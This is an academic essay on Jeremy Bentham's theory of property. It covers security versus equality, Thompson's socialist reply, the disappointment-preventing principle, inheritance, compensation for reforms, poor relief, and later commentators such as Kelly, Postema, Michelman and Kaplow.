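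Bentham still had a reason to tell legislators not to hesitate to put security before equality. In the *Fragments*, he wrote that even a known intention to level fortunes completely would do harm. An owner cannot plan if the legislature reconsiders every year whether someone else would get more happiness from his land, even if it always decides in his favour. A legislature may therefore produce more happiness by keeping to a settled rule than by judging each case separately, a view philosophers call indirect utilitarianism. The rule can have exceptions, provided owners can foresee them. Anyone who wants to take an owner's property must then show that a rule permitting such transfers would do enough good to outweigh the alarm and lost work it would cause, not just that another person would enjoy the property more.

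### Thompson's reply

Bentham intended the priority of security to protect whatever distribution of property a country already has. He observed that the man who farms the land owns it in America, rents it in England, is bound to it in Hungary and is a slave in Russia. He concluded that security requires the legislator to preserve all four arrangements, although some produce less happiness than others. But preserving the Russian master's property denies security to the slave, who has none for his own body or for anything he grows.

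Thompson thought that wage labour involved a similar conflict. He had stayed with Bentham in 1822 and wrote much of the *Inquiry* then. Kaswan's *An Equality of Security* argues that Thompson turned Bentham's four subordinate aims into a foundation for socialism, although Thompson directly mentions only security and equality.

Thompson accepted nearly everything Bentham said about the effects of taking property. He agreed that a seizure discourages the victim, alarms everyone who hears of it, and makes a man who loses part of what he has fear for the rest. But he applied this to the people who produce wealth. They work in order to enjoy what they make, so anyone who takes it without giving them something they accept in return, whether by robbery or under a law, weakens their reason to work.

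Thompson then argued that the law allowed such takings every day. Kaswan explains that Thompson did not regard a labourer's bargain with an employer as voluntary, because a labourer with no land or tools must accept the employer's terms or starve. Thompson described what people called security as "the security of a few at the expense of the plunder" of everyone else. He thought that if the law protected all producers equally, fortunes would become more equal, since most great fortunes came from force or fraud. Security and equality would then no longer conflict.

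Thompson also asked what should happen to goods that nobody has to make. If hats appeared every year without any work, enough for one or two each, he said that everyone should get the same number, because a man's twentieth hat does him little good and nobody needs a reward for making it. Bentham's fear that people would stop working would not apply to such hats, but anyone who already counted on having twenty would still be disappointed.

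Thompson's argument depends on a different idea of security from Bentham's, one that protects what people make rather than what they count on keeping. A labourer who has always worked for wages does not expect to keep the whole product, so he is not disappointed when his employer keeps part of it. An employer who suddenly lost his factory would be very disappointed. Thompson is more convincing about incentives, since people who keep more of what they produce have more reason to produce it. But tools and land also contribute to the product, and Lowenthal (1911), in *The Ricardian Socialists*, points out that Thompson thought it impossible to work out what each labourer had produced.

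Lowenthal also finds him inconsistent. In one place he says that equal security is the only way to approach equality, and in another that the two cannot be reconciled while individuals compete. His solution was co-operative communities whose members would own everything in common and agree beforehand to share the product equally. He insisted that nobody should be forced to join. This answers Bentham's argument about alarm, because people who pool their property willingly do not frighten other owners.

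It does not answer his question about who would do the dirty work, and experience did not settle the matter. Kaswan reports that the few communities people founded all collapsed within a few years. But the one at Ralahine in Ireland might have lasted longer if its founder had not gambled, so its failure is little evidence of whether equal shares make people idle.

Both men admitted that equal wealth might not produce the most happiness if people differed enough. Bentham told the levellers that a man dying for want of medicine needs more than his healthy neighbour, so shares would have to match people's wants to make them equally happy. Thompson went further, conceding in a passage Lowenthal quotes that if one human being could prove he could enjoy indefinitely more happiness than the rest, his claim ought to prevail, "like that of man above the oyster". Thompson did not expect anyone to prove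 this. He thought that nobody could measure such differences or find impartial people to measure them, and that illness and age would make the results out of date within a year.

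## The disappointment-preventing principle and its exception

Thompson doubted that anyone could measure how much different people enjoy things. Later in the same decade, Bentham proposed the disappointment-preventing principle, a rule for property disputes that requires comparing people's feelings, but only how disappointed each would be. Crimmins (1996), in *Contending Interpretations of Bentham's Utilitarianism*, traces the name to Bentham's 1826 commentary on a proposed code of land law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1829 Bentham listed the principle as one of two later improvements to his theory and called it the "one all-comprehensive rule" for arranging property.

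### The rule

Bentham stated the rule in the opening chapter of the *Pannomial Fragments*. It applies to anything several people might want, such as land, money, a public office or a title. The legislator first identifies the competitors, "actually or eventually possible", including people who have not yet made a claim, such as an heir in India who has not heard that his uncle is dead. The legislator then asks how much pain of disappointment each competitor would feel if he did not have the thing from then on, and gives it to the one who would feel the most.

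In a later chapter, Bentham defined this pain as what someone feels when he contemplates the loss of a thing that has left his "possession or expectancy" without his consent. So a person can be disappointed about something he never held, if he was expecting it. The size of the loss depends on the value he places on the thing, which may be far above its price. A portrait that would sell for a shilling may matter more to the sitter's daughter than her horse does.

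Under this rule, the legislator does not consider who would enjoy the thing most, who needs it or who deserves it. Possession counts only as a source of expectation. A plaintiff who was sure of winning can therefore beat the defendant, even though Bentham had earlier told judges to favour the defendant in a dispute between equals.

Taken literally, the rule has some odd results, because it compares one person's disappointment with another's and does not add up the disappointment of a group. Suppose fifty villagers have always grazed their cows on a common, and a stranger has bought it in good faith and borrowed money to build there. If he would be more disappointed than any single villager, he gets the common, even if the villagers' total disappointment is many times his.

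The principle could also favor a thief, since a man who has worn a stolen watch for ten years may be fonder of it than the owner, who has bought another. The Encyclopedia describes the principle as protecting "legitimate" expectations, but Bentham's rule does not contain that word. Bentham could still justify returning the watch, because letting thieves keep whatever they grow fond of would encourage theft. He could also justify letting the villagers keep the common, because there are so many of them. But both reasons concern total happiness, so they belong to the exception.

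Bentham placed the disappointment-preventing principle under a wider one, the security-providing principle, under which the legislator should protect everything that needs protection, from a person's body to his power and rank. He called the narrower principle a "modification" of the wider one, meaning that it applies the wider principle to property and other sources of prosperity, but not to the person.

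### The exception

The rule gives way when some other arrangement would produce "happiness in greater quantity, probability taken into account". Let d* be the award under the rule, and let H(d) be the total happiness that follows from any arrangement d. The exception applies when there is an arrangement d for which

E[H(d)] > E[H(d*)]

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

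H includes every effect on everyone's happiness, such as the alarm that a decision causes among other owners. The arrangement d could be an award to a rival, but the legislator could also divide the thing or sell it and share the money. The exception is therefore the greatest happiness principle itself. If people knew all the consequences, the thing would always go wherever it produced the most happiness, so the rule can decide a case only when they don't know them all.

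For this reason, the sentence Bentham added about proof matters as much as the exception. He wrote that nobody should assume an exception exists, and that whoever asserts one must prove it. A rival who merely suggests he might put the thing to better use therefore gets nothing.

Bentham did not say how strong the proof must be. A claim to a one-in-three chance of a large gain is already worth only a third of that gain. A judge who also refuses to count the claim unless the gain is nearly certain discounts it twice. It would make more sense to ask for good evidence that the chance is one in three, though even this may be hard to provide because claimants have a motive to exaggerate.

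Bentham treated nearness in time like probability. Gustafsson (2018), in *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, reconstructs his value for a pleasure or pain as

value = intensity × duration × probability × e^(−rt)

where t is the number of years until it occurs and r is a yearly discount rate. Bentham illustrated this with a rate of 5 per cent. Gustafsson thinks he chose the figure only as an example, probably because the Bank of England had used it for over a century.

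### A disputed legacy

Suppose a woman leaves £100 "to my nearest relation", and she has a nephew and a niece. The nephew ran her shop for eight years, and she often told him that the money would be his. He has ordered a loom that he can't otherwise pay for. The niece learned of the will last week. In invented units of happiness, the nephew would lose 10 through disappointment if he didn't get the money, and the niece would lose 2. A judge who follows the disappointment-preventing principle gives the money to the nephew, without asking what either would do with it.

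The niece now appeals to the exception. She would spend the £100 on apprenticing her son to a surgeon, which would add 40 units to the family's happiness if he finished his training and nothing if he did not. The money would give the nephew 6 units. If the judge gives it to him, the total is 6 − 2 = 4. If the judge gives it to the niece and her son has a probability p of finishing, the expected total is 40p − 10. This is more than 4 only if p is above 35 per cent, so she has to show that her son's chances are better than that. If nobody can tell, the nephew gets the money.

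Alarm and delay also change this threshold. If the decision would frighten other people who are relying on promised legacies, and their alarm comes to 5 units, the son's chance of finishing must be above 47.5 per cent. If there is no alarm but the benefits are ten years away, Bentham's illustrative discount rate reduces them to 61 per cent of their value, and the threshold becomes about 58 per cent.

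The judge may also find a better arrangement than either claimant has proposed. If the surgeon charges only £50, the judge can divide the legacy equally. Suppose the nephew gains 3 units from half the money and loses 5 from half the disappointment. The expected total is then 40p − 2, so dividing the money is better than giving it all to the nephew if the son has more than a 15 per cent chance. The nephew has a much stronger case against giving up the whole sum than against giving up half.

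### Kelly: happiness through entitlements

In this example the judge had only an ambiguous will as a guide, so had to estimate everyone's feelings. Kelly (1990), in the first full-length study of Bentham's theory of justice, argues that Bentham did not want property to depend on such calculations. On his reading, the legislator pursues the greatest happiness indirectly, by giving each citizen entitlements that protect their person, possessions, reputation and condition in life. People can then form expectations, make plans and pursue happiness in their own ways.

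Suppose the law gives an ambiguous legacy to the relative who lived or worked with the dead person. On Kelly's reading, the nephew then has a right to the £100, and the judge doesn't need to hear about the surgeon. If many cases are like the niece's, that may be a reason to change inheritance law for the future, but it doesn't entitle her to this money.

Kelly reads Bentham's disappointment-preventing principle as a guide to reform, and does not think Bentham wanted to preserve existing entitlements for ever. A legislator who wants to make property more equal has to upset some expectations, and under the principle he should choose the method that causes the least disappointment. Kelly describes the result as a moderate welfare-state liberalism with egalitarian leanings.

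The *Civil Code* is hard to reconcile with this, because it told the legislator to preserve even serfdom and slavery. But Crimmins notes that Kelly relied on unpublished manuscripts from about 1776, in which Kelly found Bentham less committed to protecting the existing distribution. The Encyclopedia also presents redistribution as compatible with the principle, as long as it does not disappoint legitimate expectations.

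In *Bentham, Utilitarianism, and Distribution* (1992), a review of Kelly's book in *Utilitas*, David Lyons criticised how Kelly relates Bentham's two principles. Kelly calls the security-providing principle "formal" and the disappointment-preventing principle "substantive". Lyons replied that the first does nothing formal and that the second is no more substantive than the first. He also found Kelly's philosophical vocabulary generally confusing. Bentham's own account supports Lyons's objection to the labels, since Bentham treated the disappointment-preventing principle as part of the security-providing principle. But Kelly's claim that Bentham worked through entitlements does not depend on these labels.

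Crimmins raises a more important doubt. On Kelly's account, the principle requires the legislator to count the harm a reform does to the people it disappoints. Crimmins asks how a utilitarian legislator could do otherwise, since calculating general happiness means counting harms as well as benefits. He is right that the legislator would have to count this harm anyway, but the principle also provides a rule for cases where the calculation is too uncertain to trust, by determining who keeps what is in dispute and who bears the burden of proof.

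### Postema: judges who weigh expectations

Gerald Postema's *Bentham and the Common Law Tradition* (1986) gives judges much more discretion. Ferraro (2010), in *Direct and indirect utilitarianism in Bentham's theory of adjudication*, explains that Postema's judge is a direct utilitarian, who decides each case by asking which outcome would produce the most happiness, even in a country with a complete code of laws. The judge gives great weight to the expectations people are likely to have formed from the code. But he may set a law aside when applying it would produce less happiness, so he could award the legacy to the niece even if the law gave it to the nephew.

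Postema's best evidence comes from Bentham's plan, drawn up around 1830, for an Equity Dispatch Court to replace the slow and expensive Court of Chancery. A single judge was to base every decision about the law on preventing disappointment. He would imagine himself in each party's position, estimate how strong their expectations were, and favour the party whose expectations were stronger.

The historian John Dinwiddy replied that Bentham designed this court for a country without a code. The rules of the English equity courts contradicted one another so often that nobody could safely rely on them, and a judge would do better to look at the parties' expectations directly. Where there was a code, Bentham wanted judges to promise never to substitute their own will for the legislature's. He wrote that a judge who followed his own view of the people's welfare would be exercising "not judicature,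 but sovereignty". A judge who thought a law would do harm in a particular case was to suspend his decision and propose an amendment. Once the legislature had accepted or rejected it, he would apply the law as it then stood.

Ferraro thinks Dinwiddy is right about the law of property but that Postema is partly right about legal procedure. Bentham wanted judges to weigh costs directly when deciding how to gather evidence. In one of his examples, a man faces a fine of five shillings for leaving a barrow-load of rubbish by the road, and the only witness has gone to the East Indies. No sensible judge would bring the witness back. In deciding this, the judge weighs the cost of finding out what happened, but he does not claim the power to decide that the law against leaving rubbish is a bad one.

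Ferraro adds that citizens with a clear code would build their expectations on it, so a judge who wanted to avoid disappointing them would have to apply the code. This is a strong objection to Postema because it starts from the principle he relies on. It also explains why Bentham could tell one judge to weigh expectations and another to follow the text.

But it settles only what judges may do. Dinwiddy's judge passes the difficult case to a legislature, which must decide it by asking what would make people happiest. Bentham wrote that the disappointment-preventing principle indicates the reasons for laws about property, so its exception concerns legislators at least as much as judges.

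### A large and well-proved gain

Suppose a landowner uses a spring to fill an ornamental lake. The nearby town has no clean water, and its doctors have shown beyond doubt that piping in water from the spring would save hundreds of lives. The owner loves his lake and won't sell the spring.

On Postema's reading, the owner's disappointment counts for a lot, but the lives at stake count for more, so an official who has the power to decide should give the town the water. On Kelly's reading, the owner's entitlement normally holds, and an official may not override it just because the town would gain more. The legislature may still change what owners of springs are entitled to if the new system would make people happier.

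The exception clause fits the idea of weights better. It requires only that there be more happiness before the owner's claim gives way, not that the gain be enormous or of a special kind. The doctors have also met the burden of proof. The clause does not allow an entitlement so strong that it could survive proof of a greater gain, with every loss counted.

Gustafsson's interpretation of Bentham supports the same conclusion. Gustafsson argues that, for Bentham, an act ought to be done only if its balance of pleasure over pain is greater than that of not doing it. Anyone who always follows this standard will take the happiest course available, so a legislature that knows it could save the town has not done its duty by pointing out that the lake gives some pleasure. Some philosophers have instead read Bentham as approving of any act that produces more pleasure than pain, which would allow the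 legislature to leave the spring alone so long as the lake did more good than harm.

Kelly's reading better explains why Bentham put the burden of proof where he did. If officials could see all the consequences, that burden would hardly be needed. An official who makes exceptions also changes what other owners expect, and this effect belongs in the calculation. Suppose the water is worth 100 units of happiness to the town and the owner would lose 20 by giving up the spring. If any magistrate may take property when he thinks the gain is large enough, alarm among owners everywhere may reduce their happiness by 90 units in total. If only the legislature may do so, by a published law about springs, that loss may be 10. The transfer would then lower total happiness by 10 units if a magistrate ordered it, but raise it by 70 if the legislature did.

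So the two readings disagree more about who may take the spring, and how, than about whether the town should have it. Both give the owner a presumption in his favour, which is strongest when the evidence is poor. The town can overcome this presumption because anyone can count deaths. A neighbour who said she would enjoy the lake far more than its owner does might be telling the truth, but that would be much harder to prove.

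### Whether security is more than preventing disappointment

Bentham excluded security of the person from the disappointment-preventing principle, so he must have meant more by security than preventing disappointment. A blow hurts whether or not the victim expected it. A man born into slavery may have been beaten so often that another beating does not disappoint him, though he especially needs the law's protection.

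For injuries of this kind Bentham had another rule, which forbids causing pain merely for the pleasure of seeing it. He claimed that this pleasure is never as great as the victim's pain. But he supposed that in sexual offences, including rape, the offender's enjoyment might equal or exceed the victim's suffering, though he gave no evidence for this. He still wanted the law to forbid these offences, because everyone else would judge the suffering to be far greater and would be afraid in proportion. So his case for protecting the person also depends on consequences, and in these cases on other people's fears.

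In *Overcoming Uncertainty*, Marciniak divides Bentham's idea of security into protection against offences, against disappointment and against misrule, which roughly match penal, civil and constitutional law. She argues that Kelly focuses too much on expectations, and that nobody can be safe from disappointment without some protection against crime. For example, a farmer whose legal title is perfect can still lose his harvest to thieves.

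Protection against misrule matters because governments can change what people expect. The Encyclopedia describes Bentham's writings on "indirect legislation", in which he suggested steering people's desires through education, novels and plays, and called this a "secret plan". A government that first taught its subjects to expect very little could take a great deal from them without disappointing anyone. The disappointment-preventing principle would not protect them, because they would have no expectation of keeping what was taken.

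This concern is part of a longer dispute about Bentham, in which Crimmins distinguishes authoritarian interpretations from individualist ones. Michel Foucault took Bentham's circular prison, the panopticon, as the model of a society under constant surveillance, and Charles Bahmueller found a totalitarian streak in his plan for housing and employing the poor. Kelly and Postema, despite their differences, both offer individualist interpretations, in which Bentham wanted the law to help people pursue their own ends. Crimmins attributes much of the disagreement to each side's reliance on different parts of Bentham's enormous output. He also finds a real tension between Bentham's commitment to the individual and the greatest happiness principle. Bentham's writings on property favour the individualist interpretation, but the safeguards against a manipulative government come from his constitutional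 writings, where he called for a free press and frequent elections.

An owner who never learns of a loss raises a different difficulty. Suppose a rich man keeps a chest of silver coins in his attic and never opens it. A servant takes ten coins, and the owner dies without finding out. Bentham defined the pain of disappointment as a pain of contemplation, so the owner feels none. He has suffered the evil of non-possession, but if he would never have spent the coins, losing them did not make him less happy.

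If the servant would have been even slightly disappointed to leave the coins behind, he gets them under the rule. Anyone who wants to protect the owner must then show that the exception applies. The possibility that the owner will find out may be enough. If the owner would lose 10 units of happiness on finding out, and the servant would lose half a unit by going without the coins, the owner's expected disappointment is greater when the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent.

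When discovery is less likely than that, the owner has to rely on the effects on other people. Bentham insisted that a country's laws should have a fixed text that citizens can consult. If the law allowed thefts nobody would notice, the owners of other chests would learn of it and start checking their attics. This gives Bentham a good reason to forbid such thefts, but he has more difficulty explaining what is wrong with a single theft that breaks this law and is never discovered. He can say that thieves are bad judges of whether they will be caught, and that a servant who steals once is likely to steal again. But if neither is true of this servant, and he enjoys the coins, Bentham's theory implies that the theft has increased happiness.

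## When Bentham allows holdings to change: death, compensation and poor relief

Bentham thought an owner's death gave legislators their best opportunity to make fortunes more equal, because the dead cannot feel disappointed. In the *Civil Code* he called time the only mediator between security and equality. A legislator who waits until an owner dies can divide the property without upsetting anyone's plans, because the people who receive it have not yet come to count on it.

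### Inheritance

A son who has grown up on a farm usually counts on inheriting it, and Bentham allowed for such hopes in his rules of succession. The rules have three purposes: to support the next generation, to prevent disappointment and to make fortunes more equal. He reasoned that a man's family already share his property while he is alive and often have nothing else to live on. No court could find out how much each of them was used to receiving, so he told legislators to presume it from how closely each was related to him.

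Bentham's model law gives a widow half of the couple's common property, unless their marriage contract says otherwise, and divides the other half equally among the children, daughters and sons alike. Bentham thought that any difference should favour daughters, who have greater needs and fewer ways of earning, and that laws usually preferred sons because the strongest had made them. If one of the children has died, that child's own children divide the share. Bentham rejected equal shares for every grandchild because each new birth would then reduce what the dead man's surviving children expected to inherit, so they could never plan on a definite amount.

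If there are no descendants, the parents inherit, and a dead parent's share goes to that parent's other descendants, such as the deceased's siblings. If none of these relatives exist, the state takes the estate and pays the interest on it to any surviving grandparents or remoter ancestors. Uncles and cousins get nothing. Bentham considered the objection that an uncle might be poor, and answered that a general rule should not be based on a need that arises by chance. An uncle is unlikely to have planned his life around inheriting from his nephew, and his hope of doing so is so faint that publishing the law would be enough to prevent it. Bentham was most willing to relax the rule for an uncle who had taken a dead father's place.

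Where nobody has formed an expectation about who will receive property, Bentham's axioms about gaining wealth favour equal shares, and there is no opposing reason. Suppose the children's half of an estate brings in £450 a year, and each of three children already has £10 a year. On the illustrative curve, dividing the income equally adds 1.20 units of happiness, while giving it all to the eldest adds only 0.55. In a country where eldest sons have always taken everything, a change to equal division would disappoint those who expected to inherit it all. A legislator could avoid this by applying the new law only to families whose eldest son was born after it passed.

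The owner's own feelings are harder to set aside, because he has plans for after his death. A man who saves for his daughter may stop if he learns that the state will take what he leaves. Partly for this reason, Bentham wanted people to be free to make wills. A father knows his children's needs better than the law does, and Bentham compared him to the magistrate of a little kingdom. The power to leave legacies also protects him in old age, since relatives who hope to inherit have a reason to treat him well. Bentham would still have guaranteed children a minimum share, as French law did, unless their father proved in court that he had a lawful reason to withhold it.

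These arguments also weakened the state's claim to the estates of people without near relatives. Such a person may want to provide for a faithful servant, an old friend, or a woman who was his wife in everything but law. If he cannot, Bentham wrote, he will be tempted to spend everything or exchange it for an annuity that stops when he dies. Bentham suggested letting him leave at least half as he liked, and thought the treasury might collect more by asking for less. Bentham then decided it would be better still to remove the restriction, so that childless owners would not feel inferior to others. The state would inherit only if the owner died without a will.

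This leaves little of the opportunity Bentham began with. He had good reason to worry about how owners would respond to an inheritance tax, but it could lead them to save either less or more. A father determined to leave his daughter £1,000 has to save £2,000 if the state takes half. An inheritance tax announced well in advance need not disappoint anyone, and whether it makes people save less is an empirical question.

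Bentham also expected large fortunes to break up without help from the legislator. He thought that in a trading country the rich would waste their money while the poor worked and saved, provided that the law did not protect monopolies or the entails that kept estates in one family for generations. He was too hopeful, since British wealth remained highly concentrated throughout the nineteenth century. However, landed families went on tying up their estates, so the country never fully met his condition.

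### Phasing out and paying off

The legislator can also wait for death when he wants to abolish an institution. Bentham agreed that monasteries ought to close, but thought kings had closed them cruelly and greedily, seizing their wealth and leaving the monks with bare necessities. He would only have forbidden the monasteries to admit new members. The monks could then have lived out their lives as they had planned, and as they died, the state could have put the money it saved to useful purposes. A young man who had hoped to join would have been disappointed, but he could still learn a trade, which a monk of sixty could not easily do.

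The disadvantage is delay, since a monastery whose youngest member is twenty might last another sixty years. Bentham claimed that nobody would suffer any privation in the meantime, but the last few monks in a nearly empty building would have lost much of the common life they had become monks for.

Bentham proposed full compensation for holders of useless public posts when the posts were abolished. His follower John Stuart Mill later demanded the same protection for landowners. Bentham held that the state could legitimately save money from such a reform only by turning a permanent charge into a temporary one. Suppose the state abolishes a post that pays £200 a year but keeps paying the holder for the remaining twenty years of his life. At 5 per cent interest, £200 a year for ever is worth £4,000 today, and £200 a year for twenty years is worth £2,492, so the taxpayers gain £1,508. They lose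 nothing they were counting on, since they were already paying the salary, and the holder is if anything better off, because he keeps his income without having to work for it.

Money can fully replace a salary, but not everything a person can lose. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, distinguishes compensation that gives people another means to the same ends from compensation that gives them equal satisfaction from different ends. A man whose car is wrecked can buy another, but a family whose home makes way for an airport might live more comfortably elsewhere and still lose their neighbours. When officials planning a third London airport asked residents what price would just compensate them for moving, 8 per cent said they would not move at any price. Goodin argues that forcing people to exchange one set of aims for another wrongs them even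 if they end up equally well off.

A strict utilitarian could accept sending monks away with a generous pension if it really left them as happy. But Goodin's distinction gives Bentham a reason to let them stay. It also suggests that full compensation is sometimes impossible, so the legislator must either leave the holding alone or admit that somebody will bear a loss.

Bentham recommended the same gradualism for slavery. He thought legislators should free slaves by degrees, out of regard for their owners' property, and that waiting would make the slaves fitter to enjoy their freedom. The obvious objection is that each year of delay spares the owner a disappointment by prolonging the slave's captivity, which is a much greater evil. Bentham made this kind of comparison when he considered the destitute, and there he decided against the property owner.

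### Poor relief

Bentham thought most people, even in the most prosperous society, would own little besides their ability to work, and so would never be far from destitution. Illness or a slump in trade could ruin them. A large family kept in comfort by both parents might lose half its income if one parent died, and would lose all of it if both did.

Bentham would have preferred to leave poverty to saving and charity. Relief that people can get without working weakens their motive to work, and many charitable foundations deserved that criticism. But saving could not be enough, because some people earn less than they need to live on and others earn only just enough. A third group could save for old age but don't. Some of Bentham's contemporaries wanted to let these people starve as a lesson to others.

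Bentham answered that the suffering of the destitute would be a very bad lesson. Shame leads them to hide much of it, so few people would learn of it. Those who did might put it down to bad luck, or even conclude that there was no point in being careful. And a man of twenty, whom the example was supposed to influence, hardly thinks about being seventy, so Bentham called such a remote penalty "a punishment in pure waste".

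The amount given to charity also varied from year to year, and the kindest people paid while mean people gave nothing. Bentham cited Scotland, where the poor depended on charity and got most of it from people only slightly better off than themselves. Bold beggars also did better than honest people who were ashamed to ask. A common fund could distribute gifts more fairly, but people would give less to it than to a hungry man in front of them.

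In the *Civil Code*, Bentham concluded that the state should levy a regular contribution for poor relief. He ranked a destitute person's claim above a rich person's claim to his surplus because he judged the pain of death to be greater than the pain of disappointment. Quinn (1994), in *Jeremy Bentham on the Relief of Indigence*, finds that Bentham reached the same conclusion about the levy in his unpublished essays on the poor laws, where he also considered what conditions should attach to relief.

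This argument does not appeal to equality. Suppose a landowner has £1,000 a year, a labourer has the £10 he needs to live on, and their neighbour has nothing. Moving £1 from the landowner to the labourer would add far more happiness than it took away, so if equality were the reason for relief, the labourer would have a strong claim. Bentham gives him none, because the labourer already has the necessaries of life. The destitute neighbour's claim also ends once he has the necessaries, however rich the landowner remains.

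The limit helps explain why Bentham did not expect poor relief to cause the alarm he feared from levelling. He thought relief, unlike levelling, had an obvious stopping point, when people have enough to live on. A landowner can estimate roughly what relief will cost him and plan for it, especially if he pays every year.

But the comparison of pains supports more generous relief than Bentham allowed. A labourer with a badly set leg may be in no danger of dying, but his pain is still far worse than a rich man's disappointment at having to pay the surgeon's fee. Bentham's separate reason for limiting relief to necessaries was that anything more would "punish industry for the benefit of idleness". That supports keeping relief below what a healthy adult can earn, but it has little force for an orphan of five or a man of eighty, because relief could not tempt either of them away from work.

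Bentham's idea of security did not protect the rich from taxation in general. His examples of attacks on security include taxes that spare the rich at the expense of the poor, such as poll taxes, which people owe whether or not they have any money, and taxes on lawsuits, which deny the law's protection to anyone who cannot pay.

Bentham tentatively defended taxes for fine buildings and public entertainments. He suggested that each person's share might be too small to notice, in which case it would frighten nobody. But he thought the state should spend nothing on these things until it had paid its creditors, compensated people for losses from war, crime and natural disasters, and supported the destitute.

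### When compensation is worth paying

Bentham demanded full compensation in all reforms, but some reforms impose losses on so many people that nobody could assess them all. In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the lawyer Frank Michelman describes how awkwardly American courts dealt with this problem. An owner who lost a foot of unused land to a road scheme would probably get its market value, but he might get nothing if the same scheme diverted the traffic and ruined his shop.

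Michelman thought that Bentham had come closer than earlier theorists to explaining why the state should compensate people. But a government cannot work out when to pay from a general warning against disappointing expectations. A utilitarian values security as "a shield for morale", so Michelman argued that compensation is due when refusing it would do more harm than arranging it. He turned this into a decision rule with three quantities, all measured in money.

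The net gain from a measure, B, is what the gainers would pay for it minus what the losers would demand for agreeing to it. Demoralization costs, D, are the further losses that follow if the government does not compensate the losers. They include the distress of the losers and their sympathisers at being refused, and the production lost because these people, or others who fear the same treatment, work and invest less. Settlement costs, S, are the time, effort and resources needed to arrange enough compensation to avoid D. S excludes the payments themselves, which move money from taxpayers to losers without using it up.

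A government therefore gains B − S if it pays compensation and B − D if it does not. It should reject the measure if B is smaller than both S and D. Otherwise it should go ahead, and compensate if S is smaller than D.

Suppose a city wants to build a road. In one version, the road would require demolishing ten shops whose value is easy to establish, so compensation would be cheap to settle. In a second, it would make thousands of homes slightly noisier, and settlement would be expensive because the city would have to value the damage to each home. In a third, settlement would be as expensive as in the second, but the road would be much less useful.

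| Road | B | D | S | Net gain if the city pays | Net gain if it does not | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demolishes ten shops | 100 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 70 | Build and compensate |
| Disturbs thousands of homes | 100 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 70 | Build without compensating |
| Disturbs homes, little use | 20 | 30 | 50 | −30 | −10 | Do not build |

On this test, Bentham was right to demand compensation for the holders of useless posts. The state knows who they are and what it pays them, so S is close to zero. But his demand for compensation in all reforms fails when settlement is expensive, as it is for the noisy road.

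The householders beside that road may well object that they bear a loss only because it is hard to measure. Michelman thought a government should also ask whether refusing compensation was fair, and he adapted a test from the philosopher John Rawls. A refusal is fair if the householders could see that the general practice behind it serves people in their position better in the long run than always paying, which would prevent many useful projects.

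Demoralization costs are the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. Michelman pointed out that asking owners how demoralized they would be is useless, since they do not know and have a motive to exaggerate, so a government has to judge how ordinary people would react. He also asked why a taking by the state should discourage anyone more than an earthquake does. He suggested that people can insure against random losses and then forget about them, but a majority chooses its victims and may choose the same ones again, so those who feel exposed will put their energy into defending themselves. Michelman offered this as the assumption behind existing practice and did not claim to have proved it.

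If this is true, we would expect people to be most alarmed when the government could easily have paid and did not, when the benefit of the measure is doubtful, or when one person bears a heavy loss that others escape. We would expect them to be less alarmed by burdens that nearly everyone bears at some time.

Because the test measures everything in money, it departs somewhat from Bentham. On the illustrative curve, someone with £10,000 a year would ask for about 1,000 times as much money as someone with £10 a year to accept the same small drop in happiness. So the distress of the rich weighs more heavily in D, and their losses more heavily in B, than Bentham's principle that everyone counts equally would allow. The test would also reject poor relief, because a starving man can offer almost nothing for a loaf and his gain would barely count in B. The test works better for roads and dams, provided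 that those who gain and those who lose have roughly similar incomes.

### Do expectations justify the rules that create them?

Louis Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, argues that a government cannot use people's expectations to decide whether to compensate them at all when the law changes. People will expect compensation if the government normally pays it, and won't if it doesn't. Either practice produces expectations that match it, so appealing to expectations is circular. Kaplow adds that everyone knows laws change, and that nobody is entitled to assume they will stay the same.

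This is a serious difficulty for Bentham, who himself said that the law can prevent an uncle from hoping to inherit. By the same reasoning, a country that never compensated people whose posts it abolished would disappoint nobody, since they would have taken the posts knowing the risk.

Investors would also choose more carefully without a promise of compensation. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) compares the risk that the law will change with other business risks, which governments normally leave to the market. Suppose a dye works costs £1,000 to build and will return £1,500, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the government will find it poisons the river and close it before it earns anything. The expected return is £900, so a sensible investor does not build. If the government promises to refund the £1,000, his expected return rises to £1,300 and he builds,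 although the country can expect to lose £100. In *Legal Transitions*, Adler credits Kaplow with overturning the conventional view on this point, and stresses his claim that investors who worry about the risk can insure against it.

The full compensation Bentham proposed would have had the same effect on useless posts. A buyer who is sure of compensation will pay as much for a post the state ought to abolish as for one it ought to keep.

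The best reply to Kaplow is that even if people would adapt to either rule, the legislator can still ask which rule makes their lives go better once they have adapted. If the state may take any orchard at any time, people won't plant orchards, so nobody will be disappointed by losing one. Bentham's hunter, who never expected to keep anything for long, was in much the same position. The harm comes from what people never attempt, and it occurs even if they never expected anything different. Some pain would also remain after the rule changed. A family that has to leave its home after forty years suffers even if it always knew that this might happen.

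Kaplow's case against government compensation for losses also rests on assumptions that owners may not share. For most of his argument, he assumes that governments change the law only when they should and keep to their announced policy on compensation. He acknowledges that they will be tempted to break that policy, and suggests that a constitutional guarantee or a strong custom against confiscation might stop them. An owner who fears that the majority will single him out needs that kind of protection, and he is unlikely to find an insurer who can predict what the majority will do.

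The legislator has another reason to leave people alone when they have already adjusted to a law. Shavell (2008) points out that changing to a new rule is costly and adds only the benefits that the old rule did not already provide. Suppose an old type of filter removes 80 tons of a factory's soot each year and a new type removes 90. Fitting the new one prevents 90 tons at a factory that has no filter, but only another 10 at a factory that has the old one. It may therefore be best to require the new filter only in new factories. This argument does not depend on expectations, so Kaplow's charge of circularity does not affect it. But it protects people only to the extent that changing course would burden them, as it would Bentham's elderly monks, so it does little for someone who has merely inherited money.

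Goodin encounters the same circularity in his defence of the welfare state. He asks why so many countries pay higher sickness and unemployment benefits to people who used to earn more, which is an odd way to help the poor, and answers that these benefits stabilise people's expectations. A survey that followed 5,000 American families from 1968 to 1978 found that fewer than half the people in them stayed in the same economic position. About a third became much better off and a fifth much worse off. A quarter of Americans lived at some time in a household that received welfare, half of them in no more than two of the ten years.

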